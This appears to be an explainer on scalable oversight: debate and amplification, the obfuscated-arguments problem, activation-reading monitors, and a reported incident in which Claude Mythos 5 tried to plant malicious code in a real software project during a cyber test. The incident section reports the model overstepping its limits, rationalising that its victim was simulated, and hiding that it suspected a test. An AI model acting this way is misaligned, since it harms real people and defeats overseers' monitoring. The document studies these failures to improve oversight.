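An amplified overseer is a human judge with extra computation from many copies of a model. Christiano hopes that an overseer with some fixed multiple of a computation's budget can be better informed than that computation. If the multiple were ten, an overseer with 10,000 tokens would check a model that reasons for 1,000. If the model proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, the overseer should know about the backdoor. But 10,000 tokens may not be enough to find what the same model would discover in a million.

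Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things, reasoning step by step from premises and generalising from data. Amplification is much better suited to the first. If the judge and the model agree on the positions of the diamond and the walls, copies of the model can make the six comparisons and the judge can check each one. A longer calculation needs more copies, but every conclusion still follows from premises the judge accepts.

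Trained intuition doesn't divide up this way. A copy of the model can predict which of two towers of cards will fall, because it has the same weights and so the same intuition. If the judge asks for reasons, the copies can generate arguments about angles and friction, but the answer built from them may be worse than the original prediction. If the judge accepts the prediction without reasons, the judge is relying on the model's track record, and the extra copies have added nothing.

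Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than they could, in a reasonable time, support with an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Using an expert's concepts makes the argument shorter, but the expert may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles. An honest model might also have to give the judge an argument quite unlike the way it reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 was a short argument of this kind, but one for a stock market forecast might be longer than anyone could write.

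Christiano doubts that amplification or debate alone can be enough as AI systems become more capable, because some knowledge would never come out of the process. He doesn't regard this as a weakness specific to amplification, since he knows of no other approach that makes much progress on the problem.

### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller points until the judge can settle one directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the opponent disputes a call to a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation.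 The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

Early theoretical work on debate was encouraging. It showed that a judge with limited computing power could use a debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

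In experimental debates between people, a dishonest debater could often present a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides might know that the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step was at fault. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with the factoring of a 2,048-bit number. In a slightly tidied version, the judge must decide whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors up to X and none between X and the square root of the 2,048-bit number. If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find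 the smaller factor by trying different values of X.

The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains a wrong step somewhere. A small step that the judge picks at random will be true in the honest argument and almost certainly true in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the judge could learn that checking the honest proof is much easier than factoring. But they could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying, and in those cases they saw no way to tell them from honest ones.

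A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing which of its claims are false, by choosing plausible claims that support the wrong answer and are each about 50% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand.

Honest arguments were also long. Some had about 30 claims before they were half complete, and the largest disagreement on any final point was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask.

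This greatly reduces what debate can verify. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that would survive a few errors and conclusions in the class MA, which roughly means those with a proof of manageable length that a fast checker can verify, possibly using random choices. An overseer who wants everything the model knows would therefore miss true conclusions whose only human-readable support is long and fragile.

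### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can identify a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

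In the factoring example, the estimator could give each dishonest claim a probability of about 50%. The prover knows nothing about where the smaller factor is, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is too low, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call soundness. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, and needs only about as much computation as the prover.

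This puts the honest prover at a disadvantage, because an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by assigning slightly too little probability to many of its steps. Suppose a conclusion requires all of a hundred claims to be true, and the estimator gives each of them 99%. Those probabilities would be correct if exactly one claim were false and nobody knew which, in which case the conclusion would certainly fail. If the conclusion instead needs any 60 of the hundred claims, it fails only when 41 or more are false. On average one claim is false, so the chance of that is at most 1 in 41, however the errors are related, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 97%.

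An argument of the second kind is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims can't greatly change the conclusion. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a stable argument and defend its parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of some claims given others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim by itself.

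Soundness doesn't require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol still protects against false claims, but it also rejects true ones. This is a sensible trade for a developer deciding what to reward in training. It is less satisfactory for finding out what a model knows, because a failed argument doesn't show that the model was wrong or lacked good grounds.

### Which methods find which knowledge

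The methods that overseers use differ in the kind of knowledge they can reveal.

| Method | Mainly finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | facts that are active as the model works | stored facts that the input doesn't bring up, and facts not yet derived |
| Asking for an immediate answer | stored facts and short derivations | anything the model withholds or can recall only by reasoning |
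| Asking for an answer after reasoning | facts that are hard to recall or that the model is ready to derive | anything the model withholds, and derivations beyond the budget |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on known answers | facts and abilities that the model has but doesn't show | facts for which training doesn't carry over from the known answers |
| Changing activations and watching the output | whether the model uses a fact | facts it would use only in other situations |
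| Amplification and debate | consequences of premises that the judge accepts | judgments that rest on trained intuition |

Questions have a disadvantage that the table doesn't show and that began to matter in practice in July 2026. Like a probe's test sentence, a question can activate the belief it is meant to detect, so a right answer doesn't show that the belief was active while the model was doing something else.

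### An attack that the model called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project during a test of its cybersecurity skills. AISI says nobody was harmed. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

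In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the project's maintainer as a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence it would take to change this. When a task becomes too long for its context window, the model writes a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task, in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

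After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

In the edited runs, the text Mythos 5 was working from contained evidence that it was attacking a real person, and it could draw the right conclusion when asked. By Audi's standards, it was at least disposed to believe that the attack would do harm. The experiment can't show whether it already held that belief, although it is natural to say that it knew its target was real.

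There is less evidence that the belief was active during the attack. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack in this experiment included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Often the model then wrote that the target was part of a simulation. In the other runs, the model never wrote about possible harm in its reasoning, though the belief could have been active without appearing there.

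The use-based definition gives one verdict for the model's answers and another for its actions. Its answers about the maintainer depended on the evidence that the maintainer was real, but that evidence apparently had little or no influence on its decision to attack. Elga and Rayo's table, which lists the information available for each purpose, describes this better than a single verdict does. Another part of the summary did affect the model's actions, since the instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

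Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of completing the task influences what the model concludes about its situation. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all the ones they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers also suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this.

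Anthropic found biased reasoning in related incidents, along with what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The distinction matters for what the model knew, because a model with biased reasoning may act on the false belief that nobody real is involved, while a reckless one may have no settled belief about it. A reckless model may also correctly believe that real people are involved and go ahead anyway.

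If biased reasoning is the main explanation, the incident looks more like Demski's neglect than his harmful use. The model failed to act on a conclusion it could have reached. It wasn't exploiting a fact its overseers lacked, since people at AISI could easily have established that the maintainer was real. A reporter that revealed only the beliefs behind the model's actions might honestly have answered that the target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with a separate incident at Anthropic. The company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the invalid reasoning appeared to justify it.

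An overseer could apply the broader notion by asking a separate copy of the model the question before any risky action. This would have caught many of the edited runs, but it would probably have failed in the original incident, where the summary contained none of the added evidence and the model tended to answer that the maintainer was simulated. The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

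A similar gap appeared in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models attacked less and suspected a test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are safer or only better at recognising tests. It would help to know what a model takes its situation to be without having to ask it.

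### Turning activations into text

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence is currently written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says his team has become more worried about losing this written evidence, as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

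Monitors that read activations are one response. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *LatentQA* describes a tool that works more like an activation oracle and learns from activations paired with questions and answers.

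Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a model with deliberately harmful training, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

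But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description against the right answer. The two copies could come to use a word in a way that helps rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. The copy that writes the description can also reason on its own, as activation oracles can, so it may report a conclusion that the model under study never reached.

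Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are better suited to raising an alarm than to clearing a model of suspicion. If a description of Mythos 5's activations during an attack mentioned a real victim, investigators could alter the corresponding part of the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changed. If the description mentioned only a simulation, the model might still have represented the victim in a way the description left out, or a single question might have led it to the right conclusion.
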